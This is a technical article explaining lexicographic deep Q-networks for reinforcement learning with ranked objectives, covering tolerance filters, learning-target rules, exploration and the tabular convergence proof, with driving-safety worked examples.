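# Lexicographic deep Q-networks and the convergence results behind them

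## Q-learning with ranked objectives

A lexicographic deep Q-network is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for tasks with several goals, some of which matter strictly more than others. Reinforcement learning trains an agent (a program that chooses actions) by trial and error, using numerical rewards as feedback. While the usual agent has one reward signal, a lexicographic agent has several, in a fixed order of priority. It uses a lower-priority signal only to choose among the actions that the higher-priority signals leave acceptable. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only when their first letters are the same.

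In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) built a lexicographic deep Q-network for a simulated car. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) described a family of these algorithms and proved that, under certain conditions, they converge to the right behaviour when they use lookup tables instead of neural networks. Both papers extend ordinary Q-learning, which has a single reward.

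### Q-learning with one reward

The standard model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a car near an intersection, the state might include the car's speed, its distance to the intersection and the positions of nearby vehicles, and the actions might be to brake, hold speed or accelerate. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

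The discount factor $\gamma$ gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead contributes about 0.35 to the discounted total. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, this total is finite even when the task never ends.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Its Q-value for a state and an action is the discounted reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

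$$q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then } \pi\right]$$

We write $q(s,a)$ for the highest such value that any policy achieves. An agent that knew $q$ could act optimally by taking the action with the largest value in each state, with no further planning. The agent doesn't know $q$ at the start, so it has to learn an estimate, $Q$. The difference between $q$ and $Q$ causes much of the trouble with ranked objectives.

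Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, keeps one number $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action. After each step the agent has seen a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and it moves the entry for $(s,a)$ part of the way towards a new estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The new estimate is $1+0.9\times5=5.5$, and the entry moves from 2 to 2.35.

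The tabular version converges because the expected update is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two tables multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates fall at a suitable pace, the random errors average out and $Q$ approaches $q$ with probability one.

### Deep Q-networks

A table needs an entry for every state, which is impractical when the state includes the speeds and positions of a dozen cars. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. The agent stores its experiences, each a tuple $(s,a,r,s')$, in a replay buffer, and training draws random batches from that buffer. Random draws reuse old data and break up the strong correlation between consecutive moments of driving. For each experience in the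 batch, training adjusts the network's weights to bring $Q(s,a)$ closer to $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^-(s',a')$, where $Q^-$ comes from a target network, an older copy of the weights that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally so that the target doesn't shift with every adjustment.

With function approximation, all Q-values come from shared weights, so a correction for one state changes the values of many others. The convergence argument for tabular Q-learning does not cover this case. Li and Czarnecki point out that a deep Q-network is not guaranteed to reach the true values, and they describe the learned values as very inaccurate in practice.

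### Several rewards in order of priority

With ranked objectives, the process returns $m$ rewards at each step, $R_1,\dots,R_m$, possibly with a different discount factor for each. Each reward defines an objective, and objective 1 matters most. $J_i(\pi)$ is the discounted reward on objective $i$ that policy $\pi$ earns on average from the starting states. One policy may do better on $J_1$ and another on $J_2$, so we need a rule for comparing policies before we can call one optimal.

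The lexicographic rule narrows the set of policies one objective at a time. Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of all policies, and let

$$\Pi_i=\left\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}\;\middle|\;J_i(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{i-1}}J_i(\pi')\right\}$$

A policy is lexicographically optimal if it lies in $\Pi_m$, meaning that it maximises objective 1, maximises objective 2 among the policies that maximise objective 1, and so on down the list.

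This defines the goal in terms of whole policies, but an agent can reach it by choosing one action at a time, as Q-learning does. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proved that every finite process with ranked rewards and discount factors below 1 has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, and that an agent obtains it by comparing the vectors of true Q-values lexicographically in each state. By contrast, in constrained problems, where the agent maximises one reward while keeping another within a limit, the best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts.

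Driving is the standard example of a task with naturally ranked objectives. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts avoiding collisions first, traffic rules second, and fuel efficiency or comfort last. The obvious alternative is to combine the objectives into a single reward using weights. One reason Li and Czarnecki give for avoiding a single reward is that it is hard to find weights that reflect the designer's intention.

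A small example makes the difficulty concrete. A car has three manoeuvres open to it, with these Q-values:

| Action | Safety (objective 1) | Progress (objective 2) |
|---|---|---|
| a | −0.10 | 1 |
| b | −0.12 | 4 |
| c | −0.60 | 9 |

Suppose we multiply safety by a weight $w$ and add progress. The sum is highest for c when $w$ is below about 10.4, for b when it is between 10.4 and 150, and for a when it is above 150. A designer who wants the agent to choose a might set $w$ to 200. But in another state, one action might have safety −0.10 and progress 1, and another safety −0.11 and progress 4. With a weight of 200, the agent would choose the less safe action, because the difference in safety lowers the sum by 2 and the difference in progress raises it by 3. With any finite weight, a gain in progress can outweigh a small enough loss of safety.

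Shakerinava and colleagues trace this to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty. The theory derives a single utility number from four assumptions about preferences between gambles. Continuity requires that if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ at least as good as $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. This fails when $r$ is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative, and $p$ and $q$ are both safe, with $p$ strictly better. Every mixture that contains $r$ is then worse than $q$, and the only mixture without $r$ is $p$ itself, which is better than $q$, so no mixture matches $q$. Hausner proved in 1954 that the other three assumptions still yield a vector of utilities in lexicographic order. With one such outcome, the vector has two entries, the first tracking the probability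 of staying safe and the second the ordinary utility.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a matching result in reinforcement learning. If a single reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. No weighted sum reproduces the lexicographic order, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that rank all policies in the same order.

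That statement concerns the ranking of *all* policies. Skalse and Abate also show that for any one deterministic policy there is a reward that makes it optimal. They prefer to require a correct ranking of all policies because training on a complicated task rarely ends at the optimum, so a useful reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly. If the environment is finite and known, and both rewards have the same discount factor, even a weighted sum of them can have the right optimum. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference in safety between them, and a large enough weight on safety makes that difference outweigh any gain in speed. Shakerinava and colleagues also accept that a simpler single reward may suffice in a known and fixed environment. Ranking the objectives is therefore useful mostly because the designer seldom knows the differences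 between policies before training, and the weight that works depends on them.

A constraint also requires the designer to choose a number, the limit on risk. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the methods on a path-planning problem in which the shortest route to a target cuts through an unsafe region. The penalty method and a constraint with a non-zero limit both give paths that spend some time in the region. The lexicographic method gives a path around it, as does a constraint with a limit of zero. But zero risk may be unachievable, in which case no path satisfies that constraint. Skalse and colleagues' practical argument for ranking is that it lets a designer ask for the safest achievable behaviour without knowing in advance how safe that is.

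### The tolerance filter

Taken literally, the ranking selects a in the table, even though a is only 0.02 better on safety and is three units worse on progress. Few drivers behave like that, and Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice.

Learning adds a second difficulty because learned values are hardly ever exactly tied, so under a strict comparison the lower objectives would have almost no influence. Suppose two manoeuvres are equally safe, with a true value of −0.10, but the learner's estimates are −0.101 and −0.099. A strict comparison picks the second because of noise, and progress has no effect on the choice.

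Both problems call for some slack. For each objective $i$, choose a tolerance $\tau_i\ge0$, the amount by which an action may fall below the best remaining one and still survive. In state $s$, start from all actions, $A_0(s)=A$, and filter once per objective:

$$A_i(s)=\left\{a\in A_{i-1}(s)\;\middle|\;Q_i(s,a)\ge\max_{a'\in A_{i-1}(s)}Q_i(s,a')-\tau_i\right\}$$

$A_i(s)$ is the set of actions that remain after objective $i$ is applied, and the agent takes any action from the final set, $A_m(s)$. The maximum runs over $A_{i-1}(s)$ only, so an action removed by objective 1 cannot raise the threshold for objective 2. The best remaining action always passes, so $A_i(s)$ is never empty.

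The original papers use different notation. Li and Czarnecki number the sets the same way but write the tolerance as a negative number and add it. Skalse and colleagues use a positive tolerance, by default the same for all objectives. The indices in their printed definition are off by one, so the first filter uses an undefined $Q_0$.

Apply the filter to the three manoeuvres, with the same tolerance for safety and progress:

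| Tolerance | Lowest safety value allowed | Kept set after safety | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | a | a |
| 0.05 | −0.15 | a, b | b |
| 0.6 | −0.70 | a, b, c | c |

The choice switches at a tolerance of 0.02, where b enters the kept set, and again at 0.5, where c does. Any tolerance between those two gives the same result. The reward determines how serious a wrong choice is. Li and Czarnecki discuss a safety reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If the episode ends at a crash and $\gamma$ is close to 1, a safety value under this reward is roughly minus the probability of crashing. With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent then accepts a 12% risk of crashing when 10% was available. With a tolerance of 0.6, it accepts a 60% risk to gain speed, although safety is still nominally the first objective.

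The tolerance therefore brings back a trade-off, though of a different kind from a weight. A loss of safety within the tolerance doesn't count, so with a tolerance of 0.05, b would beat a even if b's progress were 1.1 instead of 4. No gain in progress can make up for a larger loss, and c would lose even with a progress value of 9,000. The tolerance also applies anew at every decision, so a policy that uses it at each step can lose more safety in total than the tolerance for any one step.

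*Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) brought ranked objectives into reinforcement learning, using vectors of rewards compared in a fixed order. Its filter had zero tolerance, so a lower-ranked objective mattered only when options tied exactly on the higher-ranked ones. The method relied on a fixed threshold to create such ties. In the paper's example, a donkey guards two plates of food, and its eating counts only up to the amount it needs to survive. Among the policies that reach this amount, the one with the fewest stolen plates is best.

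A fixed threshold is an absolute value above which an objective counts as satisfied, and it can give quite different results from a tolerance. With a safety threshold of −0.15, the three-manoeuvre example comes out as it does with a tolerance of 0.05, with a and b both passing and b winning on progress. But in a state where the safest action has a value of −0.01, the same threshold also passes an action at −0.14, which the tolerance would reject. If the safest action has a value of −0.30, no action reaches the threshold, so the agent chooses the safest one, even if another at −0.31 would get the car much further. A fixed threshold also requires the learned values to be roughly right in absolute terms. Li and Czarnecki did not trust their network's values that far, so they replaced the fixed threshold with one that moves with the best learned value in each state.

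## How a lexicographic deep Q-network chooses actions and learns

The tolerance filter compares learned Q-values, so the agent needs a Q-function for each objective. A lexicographic deep Q-network trains these functions, $Q_1,\dots,Q_m$, at the same time on the same experience. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a network to an ordinary deep Q-network for each prioritised constraint. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, uses a single network whose early layers serve all objectives and whose output layers are separate for each. Dornheim's training reduces the sum of the objectives' errors, so a correction to the progress values can disturb the safety values through the shared layers. Separate networks avoid this but repeat much of the computation.

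### One step of training

1. In state $s$, compute $Q_i(s,a)$ for every objective and every action.
2. Usually, run the filter through all $m$ objectives and take an action from the final kept set $A_m(s)$. Sometimes, explore by taking a random action.
3. Observe the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_m$ and the next state $s'$.
4. Store $(s,a,r_1,\dots,r_m,s')$ in the replay buffer.
5. Draw a random batch from the buffer. For each experience and each objective $i$, run the filter at $s'$ as far as objective $i-1$, compute the target

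$$y_i=r_i+\gamma_i\max_{a'\in A_{i-1}(s')}Q_i^-(s',a')$$

and adjust the weights to bring $Q_i(s,a)$ closer to $y_i$.

6. From time to time, copy the current weights into the target networks $Q_i^-$.

Each action provides training data for every objective, whichever one decided the choice. The buffer doesn't store the kept sets. Step 5 recomputes them from the latest values, so an old experience still gets an up-to-date target.

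The filter has to list and compare all the actions, which, as *LPPG-RL* (2025) points out, limits the method to discrete action sets. Li and Czarnecki's car had nine actions: three levels of braking, three of acceleration, holding speed, and a lane change to either side. A continuous steering angle would need another method.

Versions differ in how they treat the last objective. Li and Czarnecki, like Skalse and colleagues, pick at random from $A_m(s)$, so the last objective has a tolerance too. In the earlier example, a tolerance of 3 on progress would make the car choose at random between manoeuvre a (progress 1) and manoeuvre b (progress 4). Nothing ranks below progress, so this tolerance doesn't help any other objective. The selection procedure in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) sets the last tolerance to zero. *Let it Cook* (2026), which adapts Skalse and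 colleagues' algorithm to agents that learn when to wait, likewise applies a tolerance to the task values and then chooses among the remaining actions by their waiting values.

### The tolerance in the learning target

The tolerance affects the action in step 2 and the target in step 5. It doesn't affect the target for objective 1, because $A_0(s')$ contains every action, but it can greatly change the targets for lower-priority objectives.

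Suppose a car merges into another lane and arrives in the state with the three manoeuvres from before. Their safety values are −0.10, −0.12 and −0.60, and their progress values are 1, 4 and 9. The merge earns no progress reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. With a safety tolerance of 0.01, only manoeuvre a is allowed at the next state, so the progress target for merging is $0.9\times1=0.9$. With a tolerance of 0.05, b is also allowed and the target is 3.6. With a tolerance of 0.6, all three are allowed and the target rises to 8.1, although the progress rewards are the same in all three cases.

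Skalse and colleagues' general version allows different tolerances for acting and learning. If the agent acts with a tighter tolerance than the one in its learning targets, its values for the lower objectives are too high, because they assume actions that the tighter tolerance rules out. Those values can be too low if the agent acts with a looser tolerance. Li and Czarnecki trained with a safety tolerance of 0.2 and then tuned it by hand before testing, so their agent may have learned its traffic-rule values under a different tolerance from the one it used in the test.

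### Three learning targets

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, divide these algorithms into a rule for selecting actions and a rule for updating values, and note that each depends on the other. An objective's values depend on which actions the higher-priority objectives allow, and which actions they allow depends on learned values. Existing algorithms handle this circularity in the update in three main ways.

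The clipped rule comes from Gábor and colleagues. In a form that learns from single experiences, it is

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow\min\left(k_i,\; r_i+\gamma_i\max_{a'\in A_{i-1}(s')}Q_i(s',a')\right)$$

where $k_i$ is the fixed threshold for objective $i$ and the arrow means "move towards". Every action that reaches the threshold gets the same value, $k_i$, which produces the exact ties that the rule's zero-tolerance filter needs. The last objective has no threshold.

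The independent rule updates each objective as if it were alone:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow r_i+\gamma_i\max_{a'\in A}Q_i(s',a')$$

Dornheim attributes it to Vamplew and colleagues. Their agent learns unclipped values and applies the thresholds only when it chooses an action.

The restricted rule is the one in step 5, which Li and Czarnecki and Skalse and colleagues use. It leaves the values unclipped, but its maximum runs only over actions that the higher objectives allow. For the merging car, with a tolerance of 0.05 for the restricted rule and a fixed threshold of −0.15 for the other two, the targets are:

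| Rule | Safety target | Progress target |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | −0.15 | 3.6 |
| Independent | −0.09 | 8.1 |
| Restricted | −0.09 | 3.6 |

The independent rule gives 8.1 because it uses the progress value of manoeuvre c, which is 9, even though the safety filter rules c out. This can lead to a bad choice one step earlier. Suppose the car could also have stayed in its lane, which is about as safe as merging and leads to a state where the best progress value is 6, from a manoeuvre that passes the safety filter. The target for staying is 5.4 under either rule. An agent with the independent rule merges, because 8.1 is more than 5.4, but the filter then rules out c and the agent gets a discounted progress of 3.6. An agent with the restricted rule stays in its lane and gets 5.4.

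More training doesn't remove the error, because the value of 9 is correct for manoeuvre c. The error comes from assuming that the car will choose c. The overestimate also spreads to earlier states, as the state before the merge inherits $0.9\times8.1$, and so on. There would be no overestimate if the best action for progress always passed the safety filter, so the rule does worst on tasks where the objectives conflict.

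Dornheim calls this a "systematic positive bias". Vamplew and colleagues had shown that learning with a table and a single set of thresholds seems possible despite the bias, but Dornheim found that it badly damaged learning in a network trained for many thresholds at once. One alternative is SARSA, which replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent took next. That action has already passed the filter, unless the agent was exploring. But SARSA needs actions from the current policy, and a replay buffer is full of actions chosen by older versions of the agent. Dornheim therefore adopted a restricted update modelled on Li and Czarnecki's.

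Dornheim's version keeps fixed thresholds and feeds them to the network as inputs, so that one network can serve many settings. The output layers for objective $i$ receive only the thresholds of the objectives above it, because its values depend on no other thresholds. With fixed thresholds, however, there may be no action at $s'$ that passes, in which case the target uses the action that the agent's selection rule would take there. The tolerance filter always keeps at least one action, so it needs no such exception.

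The restricted rule has its own drawback: the lower objectives learn from a target that shifts with the higher ones. If the learned safety value of manoeuvre b drifted from −0.149 to −0.151 while a stayed at −0.10, b would leave the kept set and the progress target for merging would drop from 3.6 to 0.9. Li and Czarnecki observe that once objective $i-1$ has converged, learning objective $i$ is ordinary Q-learning in a process whose available actions depend on the state. Until then, the kept set used to compute its target may keep changing.

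### Four objections to clipping

Li and Czarnecki abandoned the clipped rule for four reasons. Two concern the rule itself and would also apply if a lookup table replaced the network.

The rule solves only an approximate equation. It is meant to learn the smaller of $k_i$ and the true value, but the update puts clipped values back into the sum, which have already lost any surplus above the threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 5, the discount factor is 0.9, and a state has a true value of 10. Six steps earlier, with no rewards on the way, the true value is $10\times0.9^6$, or about 5.3, which is above the threshold. The clipped rule cuts 10 to 5 before discounting and arrives at about 2.7, so a plan that meets the threshold appears to reach only about half of it. Gábor and colleagues knew this. They showed that their equation gives a lower bound on the clipped true value, and accepted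 that the agent might lose optimal solutions as a result. The bound is still useful because if a policy's computed value reaches the threshold, its true value does too.

Clipping also makes sampled targets too low on average. Suppose an action earns 3 and leads with equal probability to a state with clipped value 5 or a state with clipped value 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the two totals are 7.5 and 3. Their average is 5.25, which clipping at 5 reduces to 5. A learner that sees one outcome at a time clips each total first, to 5 and 3, and those average 4. More data only brings the estimate closer to 4, because the minimum lowers totals above 5 and leaves smaller ones unchanged. Li and Czarnecki compare this to the bias that the maximum introduces in deep Q-networks, though that bias pushes values up.

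The other two objections concern errors in the network. Return to a safety reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and take a fixed threshold $k$ between −1 and 0. In a safe state, at least one action has a clipped value of exactly $k$, and suppose that it leads to another safe state $s'$, where the best clipped value is also $k$. Write $v$ for the network's estimate of that best value. The target is then

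$$\min(k,\;0+\gamma v)$$

and it equals the correct value $k$ only if $\gamma v\ge k$, or $v\ge k/\gamma$. Since $k$ is negative, $k/\gamma$ lies slightly below $k$. The network can therefore underestimate the value by at most

$$k-\frac{k}{\gamma}=\left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)k$$

before the target becomes wrong. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $k=-0.2$, this margin is about 0.002. With $\gamma=0.9$ it would be about 0.022, but such an agent gives little weight to a collision twenty steps ahead. The margin is smallest for the far-sighted agents that safety calls for.

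The minimum cuts off overestimates, so they don't make up for this. If the network's estimate is −0.15 half the time and −0.25 the other half, it is right on average, but the targets at $\gamma=0.99$ are −0.2 and about −0.248, which average about −0.224. The safe action then looks as if it falls short of the threshold, and training passes that error back to earlier states.

The last objection is that Li and Czarnecki distrust the network's absolute values. If all three safety values in the example came out 0.1 too low, at −0.20, −0.22 and −0.70, none would reach a threshold of −0.15. A tolerance of 0.05 would still keep a and b, because it depends only on the differences between values, which a shared error doesn't change. Those differences must still be roughly right, and errors that vary between actions can distort them.

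Li and Czarnecki conclude that clipping served only to treat all sufficiently good actions alike. The filter can do this when the agent compares actions, so the Q-values can stay unclipped.

### Double Q-learning with a filter

Even without clipping, taking the maximum of noisy estimates gives a value that is too high on average. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the larger estimate averages 0.5. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the next action and the other to value it. An action overestimated by chance in one set is unlikely to be overestimated as much in the other.

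Skalse and colleagues' lexicographic version has two functions, $Q_i^A$ and $Q_i^B$, for every objective. A coin toss decides which one to update. If it is $Q_i^A$, the target is

$$r_i+\gamma_i\,Q_i^B\!\left(s',\;\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a'\in A_{i-1}(s')}Q_i^A(s',a')\right)$$

and otherwise A and B swap roles. To choose actions, the agent filters on the average of the two. Li and Czarnecki used the deep-network form, double DQN, for each learned objective. There the current network picks the next action and the target network values it. They combined this with prioritised replay, which draws experiences with large prediction errors more often.

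Neither technique corrects the filter, which also compares every action with the highest of several noisy estimates. Noise tends to push that highest estimate up. Suppose several manoeuvres are equally safe, the tolerance is 0.05, and each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction. If the highest estimate is 0.05 too high and another manoeuvre's estimate is 0.05 too low, the gap is 0.1, and the agent discards that manoeuvre before considering progress.

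### Exploring one objective at a time

In Skalse and colleagues' algorithm, the agent explores in the usual way. With a small probability it chooses at random from all actions, and otherwise it filters the actions by each objective in order of priority. Li and Czarnecki worried that a car driving at random would rarely reach the intersection, and so would never learn the rules that apply there.

The procedure can pick an objective $i$ to explore at each simulation step. The agent then filters the actions using the objectives above $i$, takes a random action from the remaining set $A_{i-1}(s)$ and ignores the objectives below $i$. With the three manoeuvres and a safety tolerance of 0.05, exploring progress means choosing at random between a and b, while exploring safety means choosing at random among all three. The car can thus try different ways of yielding or changing lanes without trying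 actions it already predicts will cause a crash.

*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has the same kind of switch, a list that marks which objectives to explore. It uses two networks, one for safety and one for speed.

How well this works depends on how accurate the safety values are. If the safety network wrongly rates b as dangerous, the agent never selects b when exploring progress, so it collects no new evidence about b in that state. A table would keep the mistake until the agent explored safety. A network might correct the mistake through experience of similar states, or might make it worse. The agent therefore needs to do some exploration of safety, the top objective, throughout training. In a real car, this would include taking actions that the agent considers unsafe.

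### Rules as objectives

The objectives affect one another only through the set of actions kept, so Li and Czarnecki implement some of them as hand-written rules. A rule takes the list of remaining actions and returns a shorter one, without using a reward or a network.

The top objective, above even collision avoidance, is a rule that removes lane changes inside an intersection or towards a lane that doesn't exist. A network could have learned this rule easily, since it depends on only three yes-or-no inputs, but training was unnecessary. The two learned objectives, safety and traffic regulations, come next. The bottom objective is a rule for comfort and speed that favors accelerating up to the speed limit and discourages lane changes and extreme actions such as maximum acceleration.

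A rule at the top also improves the learning targets below it. The safety target takes its maximum at the next state over legal actions only, so it never includes the value of escaping into a lane that doesn't exist. Because the rule doesn't change during training, the next objective has a fixed set of actions from the start. But if the rule mistakenly forbids a manoeuvre that would prevent a crash, the agent can't choose it, however high its safety value.

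Each objective's network can also have its own inputs. The safety network gets the positions of the surrounding cars. The traffic-rule network gets the car's own speed, its distance from the intersection, whether the car is inside the intersection, its offset from the correct lane, and which vehicles have right of way. Li and Czarnecki consider these smaller inputs an advantage because they simplify each network's task. But under the restricted rule, the traffic-rule targets depend partly on the safety filter, which depends on where the other cars are. Two situations can give the traffic-rule network the same inputs but have different kept sets, in which case the network can only learn some average of their targets.

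The same dependence limits another claimed advantage, that a new task can reuse the values learned for unchanged objectives. A safety network can keep its values when the lower-priority traffic rules change. But replacing the safety network may make the traffic-rule values wrong, even if the traffic rules stay the same, because the agent learned those values using the sets of actions that the old safety network kept.

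### Tolerances as a share of the best value

A fixed tolerance of 0.05 makes sense only to someone who knows the scale of the Q-values. People often find it easier to give a proportion. Tercan and Prabhu's example of a slack is a traveller who is willing to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. Skalse and colleagues suggest setting

$$\tau_i=\sigma\left|\max_{a'\in A_{i-1}(s)}Q_i(s,a')\right|$$

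for some $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 when the scale of the rewards is unknown, and their experiments with LDQN, the neural-network version of their algorithm, used a proportional tolerance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* also offers a percentage version.

The absolute-value bars are necessary because the best value can be negative. *Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* keeps every action whose safety value is at least a chosen factor times the best one. If the best value is 10 and the factor is 0.9, actions with values down to 9 are kept. If the best value is −0.10, the same factor gives a threshold of −0.09, and not even the best action meets it. Negative values would need a factor above 1. The settings Skalse and colleagues print for their experiments omit the bars. Taken literally, those settings would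 give a negative tolerance for a cost objective whenever some cost is unavoidable, because the best value is then below zero.

Even with the absolute value bars, a proportional tolerance works badly for some rewards. Suppose a collision gives −1 and everything else gives 0. On a quiet road, the best safety value might be −0.01, so with $\sigma=0.05$ the tolerance is 0.0005. Just before a likely crash, the best value might be −0.5, so the tolerance is 0.025. The filter is therefore most lenient when the car is in danger and fifty times stricter on the quiet road, where noise in the safety network will determine most of the choices and progress will have almost no influence.

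The result also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but with $\gamma=0.99$ it raises every Q-value by 100. A 5% tolerance then comes to about 5, enough to allow five collisions. A proportional tolerance works better for a quantity that has a natural zero and typical values well away from it, such as travel time.

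Skalse and colleagues also mention storing the Q-values at low precision, so that the rounding error serves as the tolerance. This is easy to implement, but whether two values count as equal then depends on where the rounding boundaries fall. Rounding to one decimal place, for instance, would make −0.06 and −0.14 equal but separate −0.149 from −0.151.

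## The convergence proof for Q-tables

Under the restricted rule, the learning targets for objective 2 shift whenever the filter on objective 1 keeps a different set of actions, so it isn't obvious that the values converge. Skalse and colleagues proved that the values do converge if every state-action pair has its own table entry and five conditions hold. The result covers VB-LRL, their name for a family of value-based lexicographic algorithms that all use the tolerance filter but may explore and update their values differently.

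### The theorem and its conditions

To prove convergence, we need to know which values the tables should reach. For objective 1 this is the ordinary optimal value $q_1$. For a lower objective it is the highest value that a policy achieves if, after the current action, it takes only actions that are optimal for all the higher objectives. Let $A^*_i(s)$ be the actions that remain after objective $i$ when the filter uses the true values and zero tolerance. Then, starting from $A^*_0(s)=A$,

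$$q_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma_i\max_{a'\in A^*_{i-1}(s')}q_i(s',a')\right],\qquad A^*_i(s)=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a\in A^*_{i-1}(s)}q_i(s,a)$$

These definitions are not circular, because $q_1$ determines $A^*_1$, which determines $q_2$, and so on. A policy that takes all its actions from the final sets $A^*_m(s)$ is lexicographically optimal.

According to Theorem 1, VB-LRL converges to such a policy if it updates its values with the restricted rule (which Skalse and colleagues call lexicographic Q-learning), with SARSA, or with Expected SARSA, which averages over the actions the agent might take next. Exploration must fade, so that the probability of choosing from the final kept set $A_m(s)$ tends to one. The five conditions are:

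1. The sets of states and actions, $S$ and $A$, are finite.
2. All rewards are bounded.
3. Either every discount factor $\gamma_i$ is below 1, or every policy reaches a terminal state with probability one.
4. For every state and action, each learning rate $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1. With probability one, the rates add up to infinity ($\sum_t\alpha_t=\infty$), while the sum of their squares stays finite ($\sum_t\alpha_t^2<\infty$).
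5. The tolerance is positive and smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, for any objective in any state. In symbols, $0<\tau<d$, where $d$ is the minimum of $|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a')|$ over all objectives, all states and all pairs of different actions.

The first sum in condition 4 must be infinite so that an entry can move any distance from a bad starting value. The second must be finite so that random errors average out. A learning rate of $1/n$ at an entry's $n$th update meets both requirements and makes the entry equal to the plain average of its targets. A rate of $1/n^2$ falls too fast, because the rates after the first update add up to only about 0.64 and the entry may stop short of the right value. A constant rate fails the second requirement, and each new sample keeps moving the entry by a fixed share of its error. In their experiments with tables,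 Skalse and colleagues used a constant rate of 0.01 and explored 5% of the time throughout, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover those runs.

Each learning rate is at most 1, so their sum can be infinite only if there are infinitely many updates. The agent must therefore keep trying every action in every state forever, even as it explores less. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) shows that this is possible when the agent can reach every state from every other. It can explore with probability $c/n(s)$, where $n(s)$ counts its visits to the current state and $c$ is between 0 and 1. These probabilities tend to zero, but their sum over the visits is infinite.

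This sum must run over visits, not time steps. Suppose the agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and some state comes up only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, .... The exploration probabilities at those visits sum to 2, so the agent eventually stops exploring there. The exploration schedule that Skalse and colleagues suggest uses a sum over time steps, which does not by itself guarantee condition 4.

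### Ties and the fifth condition

Skalse and colleagues concede that condition 5 is "quite strong", because it is generally impossible to work out the upper limit on the tolerance in advance. The condition is much stronger than that if read literally, because the minimum is taken over all pairs of different actions. A single tie makes that minimum zero, so no positive tolerance can be below it.

Ties are also unavoidable in any task that ends. Skalse and colleagues define a terminal state as one where every action gives zero reward and leaves the agent where it is, so all actions there have a value of exactly zero. With two or more actions, a single terminal state therefore violates condition 5. The second option in condition 3 requires terminal states, so it could then never apply.

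Excluding ties would also defeat the purpose of ranking objectives. If no two actions ever tie on objective 1, each state has a single best action for it, so objective 2 never affects the choice of action. The theorem would still be true, but only for tasks in which ordinary Q-learning on objective 1 finds the same policy.

The intended condition is presumably a minimum over the differences that are not zero:

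$$0<\tau<\min\left\{\,|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a')|\;:\;q_i(s,a)\neq q_i(s,a')\right\}$$

This is an interpretation of the text. The version that Skalse and colleagues published in the proceedings of IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, has the original wording, and its page there lists no correction.

Two things in the paper support the interpretation. In the supplement, Skalse and colleagues discuss two actions with exactly the same true value and warn that the algorithm may wrongly treat one of them as worse if the tolerance shrinks too quickly, so they had ties in mind. They also require the tolerance to be positive, which would be unnecessary without ties. If each state had a single best action, a filter with zero tolerance would find it once the estimates were accurate enough.

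Under this interpretation, the tolerance allows for learning errors and doesn't mean that the designer is indifferent. Once the values are accurate, no action that is truly worse on a higher objective passes. In the earlier car example, a tolerance of 0.05 let manoeuvre b (safety −0.12) pass alongside manoeuvre a (−0.10). That breaks the condition, because their safety values differ by only 0.02.

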